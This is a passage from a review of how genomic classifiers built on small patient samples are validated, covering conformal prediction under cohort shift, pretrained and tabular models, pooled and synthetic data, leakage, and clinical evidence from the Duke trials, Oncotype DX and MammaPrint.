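They held out each cohort in turn. Of the patients in the other three, they used 70% to fit a logistic regression and 30% to calibrate it for 90% coverage. They repeated this with three kinds of input: the genes themselves, 50 pathway scores that each summarise a group of genes with a related function, and both together. The averages over the four held-out cohorts were:

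| Input | AUROC | Coverage | Average distance from the 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,660 genes | 0.548 | 56.4% | 36.6 points |
| 50 pathway scores | 0.563 | 91.0% | 2.6 points |
| Both | 0.549 | 56.4% | 36.7 points |

With genes as input, an average of 44% of the sets did not contain the patient's true outcome, compared with the intended 10%. Small calibration samples can't explain this, because each calibration set had at least about 137 patients and chance would move coverage by only a few points. Coverage also varied widely between cohorts. The average distance from the 90% target, in either direction, is larger than the average shortfall of 33.6 points, so coverage must have been above 90% in at least one cohort. If only one cohort was above 90%, the other three averaged about 43%.

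Shukla and colleagues then calibrated on patients from the held-out cohort itself, and coverage returned to nearly 90% for all three inputs. This is good evidence that differences between the cohorts broke the guarantee. A hospital could do the same only after recording which of its patients had died. Recalibrating also doesn't change the AUROC of about 0.55, so the extra coverage must come from prediction sets that include both outcomes more often.

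The prediction sets based on pathway scores must have reached 91% coverage in much the same way, by including both outcomes for many patients. Always predicting survival would be right for about 74% of these patients. If the sets with only one outcome were that accurate, about two thirds of all patients would need a set with both outcomes for coverage to reach 91%. A set with both outcomes is always correct, but it gives a doctor no new information about whether a patient with sepsis will survive. The pathway model's Brier score was 0.256, slightly worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every patient a 50% risk.

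Shukla and colleagues suggest that grouping genes into pathways makes a model less sensitive to differences between cohorts. That may be true, but the comparison put the gene model at a disadvantage because the coverage figures come from models with a default penalty. When the researchers chose the penalty by holding out one training cohort at a time, the AUROC rose to about 0.608 for genes and fell to 0.514 for pathways. A tuned gene model would probably have given less extreme probabilities, and perhaps better coverage. The pathway model may also have done better simply because it had only 50 inputs. Comparing it with a model that uses 50 scores from random groups of genes could test this.

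### Leaving hard cases unanswered

A prediction set that contains both diagnoses is in effect an abstention. Researchers can also make a classifier abstain directly by having it report a diagnosis only when its probability passes a cut-off, as Capper and colleagues did for brain tumours.

Abstention can be very useful when the classifier's confidence is informative. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 20 gene-expression probes to distinguish three subtypes of a common lymphoma, then tested it on 789 samples from another dataset. The classifier misclassified 129 samples without conformal prediction. Conformal prediction with a 95% coverage target reduced the errors to 26, for an actual coverage of 96.7%, but it assigned two or three possible subtypes to about 38% of the samples.

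Of the 129 errors, 112 were among those uncertain samples. The classifier's first choice was wrong for about 37% of the uncertain samples, compared with about 5% of the samples given a single answer. Pathologists would have to resolve about 300 cases by other means to avoid about 100 errors, which could well be worthwhile in cancer.

Papangelou and colleagues take this result as proof that their classifier generalises to data with a different distribution, since a statistical test had found a difference between the two datasets (p = 0.017). But the shift was mild. Both datasets used the same chip model and the same kind of preserved tissue, and the subtypes are themselves defined by gene expression. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that such tests detected a shift in every task it examined, but could not distinguish the tasks where coverage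 collapsed from those where it held.

Papangelou and colleagues also predicted response to the drug infliximab, using data from 78 patients. They used full conformal prediction, which retrains the classifier for each possible label of each new patient and so needs no separate calibration group. The ordinary classifier got two of 16 test patients wrong. The conformal version marked one of those two and one other patient as uncertain, leaving one error. Coverage was 15 of 16, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 70% to 99.8%, so the test could hardly show whether the method met its 95% target.

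Abstention fails when the classifier is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, because a confidence cut-off then removes both at similar rates. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers that abstain at low confidence, including on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the new data diverged from the training data, abstention stopped separating easy cases from hard ones. In the sepsis study, too, setting aside patients with uncertain predictions only sometimes improved the results for the rest.

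To guarantee accuracy on the answered cases, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different procedure, which picks a confidence cut-off so that accuracy above it reaches a target with a chosen probability. This procedure also needs many patients. Even for one cut-off fixed in advance, showing that at most 5% of answers are wrong takes about 60 answered calibration patients with no errors, by the rule of three. If the classifier answers for half of patients, that means about 120 calibration patients. They must still resemble future patients.

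A method can meet any limit on errors by never giving an answer. Malekpouri and Lotfi (2026), in *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design*, came close to this result in gene editing, where a short guide RNA steers an enzyme to the DNA it should cut. They used a conformal method to select guides that would cause few cuts elsewhere, with a limit on the share of bad selections. They had only ten validated guides, and the method selected nothing in at least 96.7% of their splits. When they made an ordinary tuned cut-off accept as many guides as the conformal method, the two had the same error rate.

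A study should therefore report, for each diagnosis, the share of patients left without an answer and the accuracy for the rest. Suppose a test gives an answer for only 40 of 100 ill patients and correctly identifies 38 of those 40 as ill. Its sensitivity among answered patients is 95%, but it has found only 38% of all the ill patients.

### Class-wise and shift-adjusted versions

Defenders of conformal prediction can reply that many of these failures come from using its simplest version. Papangelou and colleagues describe two alternatives.

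Class-wise (Mondrian) conformal prediction sets a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, using only calibration patients with that diagnosis. Vovk proved that the guarantee then holds within each diagnosis, so always predicting only "healthy" would no longer satisfy it. The guarantee also holds if the disease becomes more or less common, as long as the distributions of gene readings among ill people and among healthy people stay the same. But each diagnosis needs enough calibration patients of its own, at least nine for a 90% target. The smallest sepsis cohort had exactly nine deaths. With nine, the cut-off for deaths is the score of the patient whose outcome the model predicted worst.

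Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in the mix of patients by giving more weight to the kinds of patients who are more common at the new hospital than in the calibration group. Suppose the calibration group has 50 infants and 50 adults, but 95% of the new hospital's patients are adults. Each adult then gets a weight of 1.9 and each infant 0.1. Coverage again meets its target on average, but it varies about as much as it would with 55 calibration patients instead of 100.

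Age is an easy case because the proportions are known. With thousands of genes, researchers would have to estimate how much more common each patient's whole expression profile is in the new hospital. When there are more genes than patients, a linear rule can separate the two hospitals perfectly, and the estimated weights then approach zero or infinity.

Weighting also assumes that the same readings imply the same diagnosis in both places. Coverage can fall sharply when this assumption fails. Malekpouri and Lotfi calibrated predictions of how efficiently one enzyme cuts with different guides, then applied them to two engineered versions of that enzyme. About 95% of the guides were the same, so there was almost nothing to reweight, but coverage fell from 90% to 18% for one version and 51% for the other. In three other cell lines, coverage was between 8% and 14%.

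Recalibrating on 50 measurements from the new setting brought coverage back to about 90% in every case. Mehrtens and colleagues got a similar result with 1,000 images from new hospitals. The CRISPR figures are so uniform that they are probably averages over many calibrations. A hospital that calibrates once on 50 patients would still have an 11% chance of coverage below 85%. Many hospitals could realistically find 50 local patients with known diagnoses. Recalibrating on them would restore coverage, but if the classifier ranks patients poorly, its prediction sets would still include both diagnoses for most patients.

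Hierarchical conformal prediction is designed to give a guarantee before a new hospital has any labelled patients. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), which extends the method, states the assumption that whole groups, such as hospitals, are exchangeable, as are the patients within each group. The number of hospitals then limits the guarantee, much as the number of patients does in the simple version. With three earlier hospitals, a new one has a one in four chance of being the most unusual of the four, so no guarantee above 75% is possible unless some sets include every diagnosis regardless of the readings. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine earlier hospitals. Korkmaz's ovarian cancer data, with 14 studies, would be enough for that, but the sepsis data would not.

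## Do pretrained models, pooled cohorts or synthetic patients solve the small-sample problem?

The main options for a researcher who can't recruit more patients are to start from a model pretrained on a large dataset, pool their data with public cohorts, or generate synthetic patients. Only pooling adds real patients whose diagnosis or outcome is known.

### Models pretrained on gene expression

Public archives hold expression profiles from hundreds of thousands of people, mostly without the outcome a given study needs. A neural network can still learn from these profiles how genes vary together. In a common form of pretraining, the network learns to predict the hidden readings of some genes from the readings of the rest. Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation learned in this or a similar way from single cells. BulkFormer learned from over 500,000 samples of bulk tissue, which most clinical studies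 measure.

To use such a model on 200 patients, a researcher runs each patient's profile through it to get a list of numbers called an embedding. The researcher then trains an ordinary classifier on the 200 embeddings and diagnoses. The researcher can also adjust some of the pretrained weights using data from the study's own patients, which *Leveraging single-cell foundation models for accurate survival outcome prediction* describes as an effective strategy.

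An embedding is much shorter than a list of 20,000 genes, but BulkFormer's still has 643 numbers, enough for a linear rule to fit any set of diagnoses for 200 patients perfectly. The embedding may also lose a weak disease signal, because the network is pretrained to capture the main patterns of gene activity, whatever their cause.

Models trained on single cells are also poorly matched to tumour samples. According to *A large-scale foundation model for bulk transcriptomes*, single-cell sequencing typically detects about 3,000 genes per cell, compared with about 16,000 in a bulk sample. *Diagnosing Single-Cell Foundation Model Failures on Adult and Pediatric Glioma* reports that Geneformer and scGPT were trained on non-malignant cells, so tumour cells fall outside their training data.

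### Pretrained tabular models

TabPFN's developers trained it on millions of artificial tables, each with some labels hidden, until it could predict the hidden labels from the rest of the table. A researcher gives it the readings and diagnoses of the study's patients and the readings of a new patient, and it returns a probability for the new patient's diagnosis. Its weights do not change, and there is usually nothing to tune.

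TabPFN adds a general assumption about how columns and labels tend to be related, but no facts about genes or disease. Penalised regression makes a much simpler assumption, that small weights are more likely than large ones.

Two models from late 2026 apply the same idea to gene expression. *GeneICL* (Bohl, Theus and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on generated expression profiles with artificial labels. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (Wang, Purucker and colleagues, 2026) describes PRTS, a model trained on 6.0 million tasks built from 581,503 real profiles.

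### How they compare with penalised regression

Bohl and colleagues tested 27 classification problems with a median of 144 patients, including response to chemotherapy, cancer relapse and rejection of a transplanted kidney. Wang and colleagues tested 175 problems, 54 of them with a yes-or-no outcome. The median cohort in their whole collection had 107 people. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | GeneICL benchmark (27 problems) | PRTS benchmark (54 problems) |
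|---|---|---|
| PRTS | not tested | 0.780 |
| GeneICL | 0.741 | 0.758 |
| TabPFN (version 3 or 3.5) | 0.726 | 0.769 |
| Penalised regression | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Random forest | 0.690 | 0.749 |
| BulkFormer embeddings | 0.683 | 0.672 |
| scFoundation embeddings | 0.669 | not tested |
| scGPT embeddings | 0.613 | not tested |

The problems differ between the two columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

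The embeddings performed worse than the expression data they were computed from. Bohl and colleagues fitted an elastic net to the expression data and to each model's embeddings. With the same method, the score fell from 0.735 on the expression data to 0.683 on BulkFormer's embeddings, which suggests that the embeddings lost useful information.

The tabular models were about as good as penalised regression. GeneICL's AUROC was 0.006 higher than the elastic net's, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, was lower (0.588 against 0.621). Bohl and colleagues excluded problems on which TabPFN-3 had an AUROC of 0.55 or less, so the averages are higher than a researcher should expect for a new clinical question. This selection may also have favoured tabular models.

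PRTS has a clearer lead. Wang and colleagues score every type of outcome with a rank correlation, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1 for a yes-or-no outcome. Over all 175 problems, PRTS averaged 0.376 and penalised regression 0.351, a difference larger than chance would explain. PRTS or TabPFN also scored best on every measure of how good the predicted probabilities were, and better probabilities may be more useful to doctors than a slightly better ranking.

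The lead over penalised regression disappeared when the labelled patients came from one cohort and the new patients from another. On those 62 problems, the difference in rank correlation was 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.025 to 0.026. An earlier version of the analysis had shown a lead of 0.050. That version was meant to give the competing methods the 2,000 most variable genes, but it rescaled all the genes to the same variance before ranking them, so the selection was arbitrary. Wang and colleagues found the error, reran the comparison and published both sets of results.

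Other comparisons are also mixed. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025), an early version of TabPFN almost matched logistic regression on 57 bladder samples with 22,283 gene readings each, and beat two other methods. This was a good result for a model designed for at most 100 columns. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Models for Predicting Cancer Outcomes* tested nine single-cell models on six cancer tasks. The models were good at labelling cells within tumours but had little advantage over simpler methods in predicting patients' outcomes.

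*Benchmarking gene expression foundation models on bulk RNA-Seq data* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. Kim and Lee predicted mutations in six genes across many cancers, using the large public collection The Cancer Genome Atlas. The AUROC was 0.870 for the single-cell model CellFM, 0.858 for scFoundation, 0.827 for BulkFormer and 0.822 for Geneformer. These results show that single-cell models can carry over to bulk tissue. But Kim and Lee don't report a comparison with regression fitted directly to the gene expression data, so the scores don't show that pretraining improved the predictions.

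Adding patients improved predictions far more than using a better model did. Wang and colleagues tested PRTS and TabPFN on 43 TCGA problems. With 32 labelled patients, PRTS had a rank correlation of 0.264 and TabPFN had 0.256. With all available labelled patients, the correlations were 0.437 and 0.417, respectively.

### Pooling public cohorts

Pooling adds patients with the outcome of interest and makes a classifier less likely to depend on a single laboratory's methods. Wang and colleagues measured the benefit on 73 prediction targets whose outcomes they withheld. Predictions based on several other cohorts had a rank correlation 0.035 higher than predictions based on one (95% interval 0.017 to 0.054). For a yes-or-no outcome, this is a gain of about 0.02 in AUROC. Penalised regression on the same pooled patients did about as well as the pretrained model, PRTS, so the gain did not depend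 on using PRTS.

A few local patients can improve a model's predictions more than a large number from elsewhere. On the 62 cross-cohort problems, adding 20 labelled patients from the new cohort raised PRTS's rank correlation from 0.341 to 0.389.

Pooling can help across organs. *Decoding the hallmarks of allograft dysfunction with a comprehensive pan-organ transcriptomic atlas* combined seven datasets with 279 biopsies from donated kidneys and livers. Its model predicted which organs would function poorly after transplantation with an AUROC of 0.89. Tingle, Kourounis and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining BulkFormer and TabPFN to predict post-transplant function from kidney biopsies* that the atlas's multi-organ models consistently outperformed its single-organ ones, but that the atlas gives no separate result for kidneys.

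If the outcome is more common in one organ or cohort than in another, a pooled classifier can score well by detecting which one a sample came from, just as it can by detecting batches that correlate with diagnosis. Researchers should therefore report results for each cohort or organ separately.

Cohorts also record different outcomes. *Targeting the NSUN2–DHODH axis reverses ferroptosis resistance and oxaliplatin resistance*, a study of colorectal cancer, assembled seven datasets with 1,550 patients and three types of clinical outcome. Such outcomes are not interchangeable, because a patient who dies of a heart attack counts as an event in a study of overall survival but not in one that counts only recurrences. Researchers can analyse each outcome separately and compare the results, but then each analysis has fewer patients.

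Merging cohorts can introduce errors even when the outcome is chosen correctly. Wang and colleagues found that their own collection contained incorrect survival data for one colorectal cohort, GSE14333. Months had been recorded as years, and the labels for patients whose cancer returned had been swapped with those for patients whose cancer had not. A classifier trained on those labels would have learned to predict the opposite outcome.

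Platform differences also limit pooling. Researchers can normally use only the genes that every cohort measured, and they have to deal with batch effects before or during training.

### Artificial patients

SMOTE is the best-known way of generating extra patients for a rare class. The program picks a real patient x from that class and another patient z from among x's nearest neighbours in the class, then calculates

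artificial patient = x + u(z − x)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Each artificial reading lies between two real ones. If the real patients share a chance pattern, the artificial patients will share it as well.

Suppose a study has ten patients with a rare disease, and a gene's readings have a standard deviation of 1 across such patients. The average of the ten will typically miss the true average by about 0.32. If a researcher adds 90 artificial patients generated with SMOTE and treats all 100 as independent, the calculated standard error falls to about 0.08, but the average is no closer to the true one. The artificial patients also have only roughly two thirds of the variance of real ones, which can make the classes look easier to separate than they are.

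The same limit applies to more elaborate generators. A variational autoencoder, for example, learns to compress expression profiles into short lists of numbers and to rebuild the profiles from those lists. It then produces new profiles from random lists. If researchers train it only on their own 40 patients, its output depends on those patients and random numbers, so it can't contain anything about the disease that wasn't already in the data.

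A generator trained on other people's data adds information. Bohl and colleagues trained one on 547,829 public profiles and used the profiles it generated to pretrain GeneICL. Pretraining on generated profiles worked about as well as pretraining on real ones for classification (AUROC 0.741 against 0.735) and slightly better for predicting continuous outcomes. But the pretraining labels came from random functions, so the model learned about gene expression from the generated profiles, not about any disease.

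Artificial patients created before the data are split into training and test sets can be blends of test patients, so Simson and colleagues used SMOTE to create them only inside the training folds of their multiple sclerosis study. Researchers who train their own generator must likewise retrain it for each fold without that fold's test patients.

Oversampling also distorts the predicted probabilities, as does any study in which the disease is more common than in the clinic. If SMOTE raises the share of ill patients from 10% to 50%, a patient whose true risk is 10% will get a predicted risk of about 50%. Researchers can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by nine in this example, but any overconfidence from the reduced variation remains. Researchers who want to detect more of the rare cases can often do so by lowering the classifier's cut-off, which doesn't change the probabilities.

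Synthetic patients also cannot replace real patients in the test set. Simson and colleagues' held-out group included only nine healthy controls. The top-ranked classifier identified seven of them correctly, a specificity of 78% with an exact 95% confidence interval from 40% to 97%. Using SMOTE to add controls to the training set would not narrow that interval, however many it added.

### When pretraining data contain the test patients

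Pretraining creates a new way for test data to leak into training. Many models are pretrained on the same public archives that supply the test cohorts, so a researcher can split a dataset correctly and still test on patients whose data were in the pretraining set.

If pretraining included the test patients' expression profiles but not their diagnoses or outcomes, the leak is probably small, like that from an unsupervised gene filter run on all the patients. It could be much larger if diagnoses or outcomes were included too. A tabular model trained only on artificial tables avoids this leak.

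The simplest check is to compare sample identifiers. Bohl and colleagues removed every profile that contributed to their benchmark before training their generator, and *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data* describes removing 9,946 overlapping samples. When researchers can't remove samples from a finished model, they can choose one that was trained without them. *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings* (2025) tested on TCGA and used only models whose training data excluded it.

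Identifiers can miss patients who appear in two datasets under different names. Wang and colleagues had separated their development and test cohorts using identifiers, publications and recorded overlaps, but an independent reanalysis still found shared patients. They then searched in three other ways:

- They read the notes and exclusion records for each cohort.
- They looked for survival times that coincided between cohorts, and estimated how many would coincide by chance.
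- They looked for pairs of samples that were each other's closest match in gene expression. A pair counted only if its correlation was at least 0.5 and exceeded that of the next-best person by at least 0.2. To set these limits, they used cohorts with different diseases, which should not share patients.

The search linked 34 of the 174 test cohorts to development cohorts. One, GSE17536, was almost entirely contained in GSE14333: 169 people matched by gene expression. The colorectal cancer study that pooled public cohorts lists both datasets among its sources. Anyone who combines them without removing the duplicates counts most of the GSE17536 patients twice.

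The overlap did not explain PRTS's lead over TabPFN, which was 0.013 on the full set and 0.015 after Wang and colleagues dropped the 38 affected problems.

If a developer does not disclose the pretraining data, researchers can test the model on patients whose data have never been public. Hu and colleagues used commercial breast and lung cancer data to test UCE, a model pretrained on single cells. Principal components, the combinations of genes that vary most between patients, gave a higher AUROC than UCE's embeddings in seven of eight tasks.

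### Better predictions still need testing

A stronger model may classify patients better, but researchers need about as many independent patients to test it as they would for a weaker one. With 107 patients, half of them ill, an AUROC of 0.78 has a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.87. This interval is far wider than the gap between PRTS and penalised regression, which Wang and colleagues could detect only by averaging over many cohorts. *TabPFN Unleashed* (2025) shows the same problem with 85 brain tumour samples. An adapted TabPFN scored 86.7% and an ordinary neural network 85.5%, but each method's results varied by 7 to 9 percentage points between runs.

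Tingle and colleagues used BulkFormer and TabPFN together to predict which transplanted kidneys would be slow to start working. In 34 kidneys, nine of which were slow, the combination had an AUROC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.97). TabPFN alone did no better than chance, so BulkFormer's embeddings seem to have helped. However, Tingle and colleagues tried several ways of summarising BulkFormer's output and highlighted the one that scored best on these same kidneys.

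Tingle and colleagues argue that the usual corrections for overfitting don't apply, because neither model's weights changed. But choosing the best of several methods can inflate a result even when no weights change. When they ran the same method on a separate set of 263 kidneys, it again ranked first, but its AUROC was only 0.59 (0.52 to 0.67). They attribute the difference to the timing of the biopsies. The 34 kidneys were biopsied after cold storage and an hour of warm perfusion, which gives injuries time to affect gene expression. Surgeons took the other biopsies when they removed the kidneys from the donors. This explanation is plausible, but chance and the choice of method could also account for part of the difference.

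Pretrained models can help researchers decide whether a larger study is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues used PRTS on pilots of 30 people to forecast the rank correlation it would reach in the full cohort. The forecasts missed by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.27 when the researchers used the pilot's own result as the forecast. For a yes-or-no outcome, an error of 0.18 is about 0.09 in AUROC, enough to mistake a classifier at 0.65 for one at 0.74.

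## What must a genomic classifier show before it guides treatment?

A classifier can predict accurately in new patients without helping them, for example if their doctors would have chosen the same treatment anyway. Evaluators therefore look for evidence at three levels, which Simon (2009) sets out for cancer tests in *Pitfalls in the Development and Validation of Prognostic & Predictive Biomarker Classifiers*.

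### Three levels of evidence

Analytical validity means that the assay gives the same result when a laboratory repeats it on the same sample. *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* (Dantone, Lacsamana and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this for software that estimates risk from microscope slides and clinical data. The checks included whether results agreed between repeat runs by one operator, between operators, and between laboratories. A gene-expression test needs similar checks, plus some for the tissue itself, because RNA breaks down if a sample waits too long before processing.

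Clinical validity means that a classifier's result tracks the disease or outcome in patients whose data were not used to build it. Westenend, Meurs and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of precisebreast, a digital prognostic test*, measured how well another slide-based test predicted recurrence in 739 Dutch patients with early breast cancer, followed for a median of 8.8 years. Held-out accuracy, AUROC and calibration are all evidence about clinical validity.

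Clinical utility means that patients do better when doctors use the test than when they don't. "Better" can mean longer survival, or the same survival with less treatment. The OPTIMA trial in breast cancer, for example, randomly assigned patients either to chemotherapy or to treatment chosen by a gene test, and compared how many stayed free of cancer.

Evidence that doctors act on a test does not establish its clinical utility, because a useless test could also change doctors' decisions and raise their confidence if they believed in it. *Breast Cancer Index prompts 4 in 10 physicians to change extended endocrine therapy choice* (Friedman, 2026) reports evidence of this kind. In an analysis of nearly 3,000 patients, a genomic test led more than 40% of physicians to change their decisions about prolonging hormone therapy, and the number who felt highly confident in their decisions rose by nearly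 25%.

A test can be useful even if it predicts only how a patient will fare, not how well a drug will work. Suppose chemotherapy cuts every patient's risk of recurrence by a quarter. One woman's risk falls from 40% to 30%, while another's falls from 4% to 3%, a reduction that may not be worth the side effects. Doctors call a test prognostic if it separates these two women. They call it predictive if it identifies patients in whom the drug works better or worse than usual. This is much harder to establish because it requires comparing treated and untreated patients at each level of the score.

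### Locking the classifier

Before any of this testing, researchers have to lock the classifier by fixing its genes, weights, preprocessing and cut-offs, because a trial can't assign patients by an incomplete rule. Simon (2007), in *Development and validation of biomarker classifiers for treatment selection*, points out that a list of genes isn't enough. Two laboratories could measure the same 50 genes, weight or scale them differently, and recommend different treatments for the same patient.

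Locking also keeps the validation patients independent, because a cut-off adjusted to fit their results would need new patients to test it. In a lymphoma study that Simon gives as a good example, Rosenwald and colleagues compared several kinds of predictor on two thirds of their samples, agreed on one fully specified model, and only then opened the data for the remaining third. They made no adjustments afterwards.

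Developers can easily forget to lock the preprocessing. A classifier that rescales each patient's readings using the other samples in the batch isn't really locked. Developers can improve a locked classifier, but the result is a new version, and good results for the old version apply to it only to the extent that both classify the same samples the same way.

### Evidence from stored samples

A study of ten-year survival normally takes more than ten years. Researchers can avoid most of the wait if an earlier trial kept tumour tissue from its patients. They run the locked classifier on the stored samples and compare its results with the outcomes the trial has already recorded. If the trial assigned chemotherapy at random, they can also compare outcomes with and without chemotherapy, separately for patients with low and high scores.

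This is much stronger than an ordinary look back through hospital records, where doctors will have given chemotherapy to the patients they were most worried about. But it leaves more room for selective analysis than a new trial does, because the outcomes already exist. In 2009, Simon, Paik and Hayes proposed conditions in *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers*:

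- Enough of the trial's patients must have usable tissue for the sample to represent the whole trial. Small tumours often leave nothing to store.
- The assay must work reliably on old tissue.
- The researchers must write down the analysis plan before running the assay, for a single locked classifier.
- A second, similar trial must confirm the result.

### The Duke trials

At Duke University in North Carolina, doctors assigned chemotherapy by gene signatures that had met few of these conditions.

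In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke published *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics* in *Nature Medicine*. For each drug, they picked very sensitive and very resistant lines from a standard panel of about 60 cancer cell lines, then built a signature from the genes whose expression differed between the two groups. They reported that many of these signatures also predicted which patients would respond. The paper attracted a lot of interest because oncologists often have to choose among several drugs with little evidence of which will work.

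Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two of the centre's statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to examine it. The two could not reproduce the results. In a letter to *Nature Medicine* in November 2007, written with Jing Wang, they reported that the published gene lists were wrong because an off-by-one error had replaced each gene the software chose with the one next to it. The software also let the test data alter the model. When the three kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were poor. Potti and Nevins replied that their findings stood.

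Meanwhile, Duke opened three trials, two in lung cancer and one in breast cancer, in which the signatures determined which drug a patient received. More than 100 patients enrolled.

Baggerly and Coombes published a longer reanalysis, *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, in a statistics journal in 2009. They found that some of the data had the sensitive and resistant labels reversed. Some test samples appeared more than once, and a few of those were labeled both sensitive and resistant. They warned that the errors might be putting trial patients at risk, since a signature with reversed labels would lead doctors to choose the drug least likely to help.

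Duke suspended the trials that autumn and asked outside experts to review the methods. During the review, Baggerly sent the university a critique of newly posted data, but administrators did not give it to the reviewers. The reviewers supported the method, and the trials resumed in early 2010.

The trials stopped again in July 2010, after *The Cancer Letter*, a trade newsletter, reported that Potti had falsely claimed to have been a Rhodes Scholar. More than 30 statisticians and other scientists also wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) asking for the trials to be suspended. Duke closed them permanently that November, and Potti resigned. The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* retracted one of the group's papers the same month, *Nature Medicine* retracted the 2006 paper in January 2011, and other journals later retracted more of the group's work.

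In March 2012, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published *Evolution of Translational Omics*, a report on the affair and on genomic tests in general. The report recommends that researchers make data and code available, lock the whole computational procedure, and confirm it on samples not used to build it. A laboratory certified for patient testing should then validate the assay. A trial should use the test to direct treatment only after these steps are complete.

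### Error, weak validation and misconduct

The Duke case had elements of overfitting and fraud, along with clerical mistakes, and different safeguards would have caught them.

Cross-validation can't detect labels that are reversed throughout a dataset, because the classifier is both trained and tested on the reversed labels, so its accuracy doesn't change. Baggerly and Coombes found the reversed labels and shifted gene lists by trying to reproduce each published result from the raw data. They had to infer many of the steps because the papers didn't describe them fully. They thought such simple data errors were common in the field.

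Letting the test data influence the model was a validation failure that an honest team could also have made. Starting trials with predictors that were not locked was another validation failure. The Institute of Medicine reported that NCI scientists examined another Duke predictor, intended for a lung cancer trial, and found that rerunning it on the same data could move a patient from one risk group to another.

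The federal Office of Research Integrity concluded in 2015 that Potti had falsified data. A grant application had stated that six of 33 patients responded to a drug, when only four had enrolled and none had responded. In a submitted manuscript, he had reversed the recorded responses of 24 of 133 patients, which made a predictor look more accurate. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A blinded external test would probably have exposed all of these problems, and it would have cost far less than three clinical trials. If an independent group holds the patients' outcomes and the developers must submit a locked classifier, reversed labels, leakage and altered data all show up as poor predictions.

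### Oncotype DX

Oncotype DX also began with a few hundred patients and is now one of the most widely used genomic tests in cancer care. It measures the activity of 21 genes in a breast tumour and returns a score from 0 to 100. *Using AI in research to assess breast cancer recurrence risk* explains this for patients and comes from ECOG-ACRIN, the US research group that ran the test's largest trial.

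Simon attributes much of the test's success to its developers' focus on a specific treatment decision. Women whose breast cancer responds to oestrogen and has not reached the lymph nodes usually take a hormone-blocking drug such as tamoxifen after surgery. Most never have a recurrence, but in the 1990s many also received chemotherapy as a precaution. The developers wanted to identify women who could safely skip chemotherapy, so they studied women with this type of cancer who had taken tamoxifen alone.

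The developers of a 21-gene cancer test began with 250 candidate genes, chosen from earlier research, and measured them in 447 patients from three studies. Starting with a short list avoids much of the trouble with small datasets, because even if all 250 genes were irrelevant, a search at a p-value cut-off of 0.001 would give a false hit only about a quarter of the time. The developers kept 16 cancer genes that performed consistently across the three studies and added five reference genes to correct for the amount and quality of RNA in the sample. They then locked the test's formula and cut-offs.

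Paik and colleagues published the validation in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004, using stored tissue from the tamoxifen patients in a completed trial called B-14. They obtained scores for 668 women:

| Score | Patients | Distant recurrence within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 338 | 6.8% |
| 18 to 30 | 149 | 14.3% |
| 31 or over | 181 | 30.5% |

This is good evidence of clinical validity, but it doesn't show who benefits from chemotherapy, because none of these women had it. To study that, Paik and colleagues used data from 651 women in another completed trial, B-20, which had compared tamoxifen alone with tamoxifen plus chemotherapy. Chemotherapy appeared to help women with high scores a great deal and women with low scores hardly at all.

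However, the 447 patients used to build the test included the women in B-20's tamoxifen-only group but not those in its chemotherapy group. Overfitting would therefore exaggerate the difference in recurrence between high and low scorers only in the tamoxifen group. High scorers would seem to do especially badly without chemotherapy and low scorers especially well, which would make the test appear to predict who benefits from chemotherapy. A later study of stored samples from 367 women in a different trial, S8814, had no such overlap and found a similar pattern, though with wide confidence intervals.

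The TAILORx trial then tested the score prospectively in women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. It registered 10,273 women from 2006. Those with scores of 10 or less had hormone therapy alone, and those with scores of 26 or more also had chemotherapy. The organisers had lowered the cut-offs from 18 and 31 to reduce the risk of undertreatment. The right treatment was least clear for women with scores from 11 to 25, so the trial randomly assigned the 6,711 eligible women in this range to have chemotherapy or not.

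Sparano and colleagues reported the main results in 2018. After nine years, 83.3% of the women on hormone therapy alone were alive without invasive cancer, compared with 84.3% of those who also had chemotherapy. Overall survival was 93.9% with hormone therapy alone and 93.8% with both. Women aged 50 or under were an exception, as those with scores of 21 to 25 had about 6.5 percentage points fewer distant recurrences with chemotherapy.

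This result came 14 years after the first validation paper, and the stored samples had suggested the same conclusion almost from the start.

### MammaPrint and the MINDACT trial

MammaPrint had a less promising beginning. Van 't Veer and colleagues trained its 70-gene signature on 78 women in the Netherlands and published it in 2002, in the breast cancer study whose error rate rose sharply under full cross-validation. In a larger Dutch cohort of 295 women, those with a poor-prognosis signature developed distant metastases at about five times the rate of the others, but that cohort included 61 of the original patients.

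In 2006, Buyse and colleagues applied the signature, unchanged, to 302 women from other European hospitals. The ratio fell to about 2.3, but ten-year survival was still about 89% in the low-risk group and 69% in the high-risk group. These figures varied little with the predictions of a standard clinical calculator. The signature therefore did predict survival, though less strongly than the early studies had suggested.

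The MINDACT trial tested the MammaPrint signature in 6,693 women. Each woman had two risk estimates, one from MammaPrint and one from clinical features such as tumour size and grade. If both were high, she was advised to have chemotherapy, and if both were low, she was not. If they disagreed, she was randomly assigned to have one or the other guide her treatment. Women whose estimates agreed were not randomised because their treatment would have been the same whichever estimate was used.

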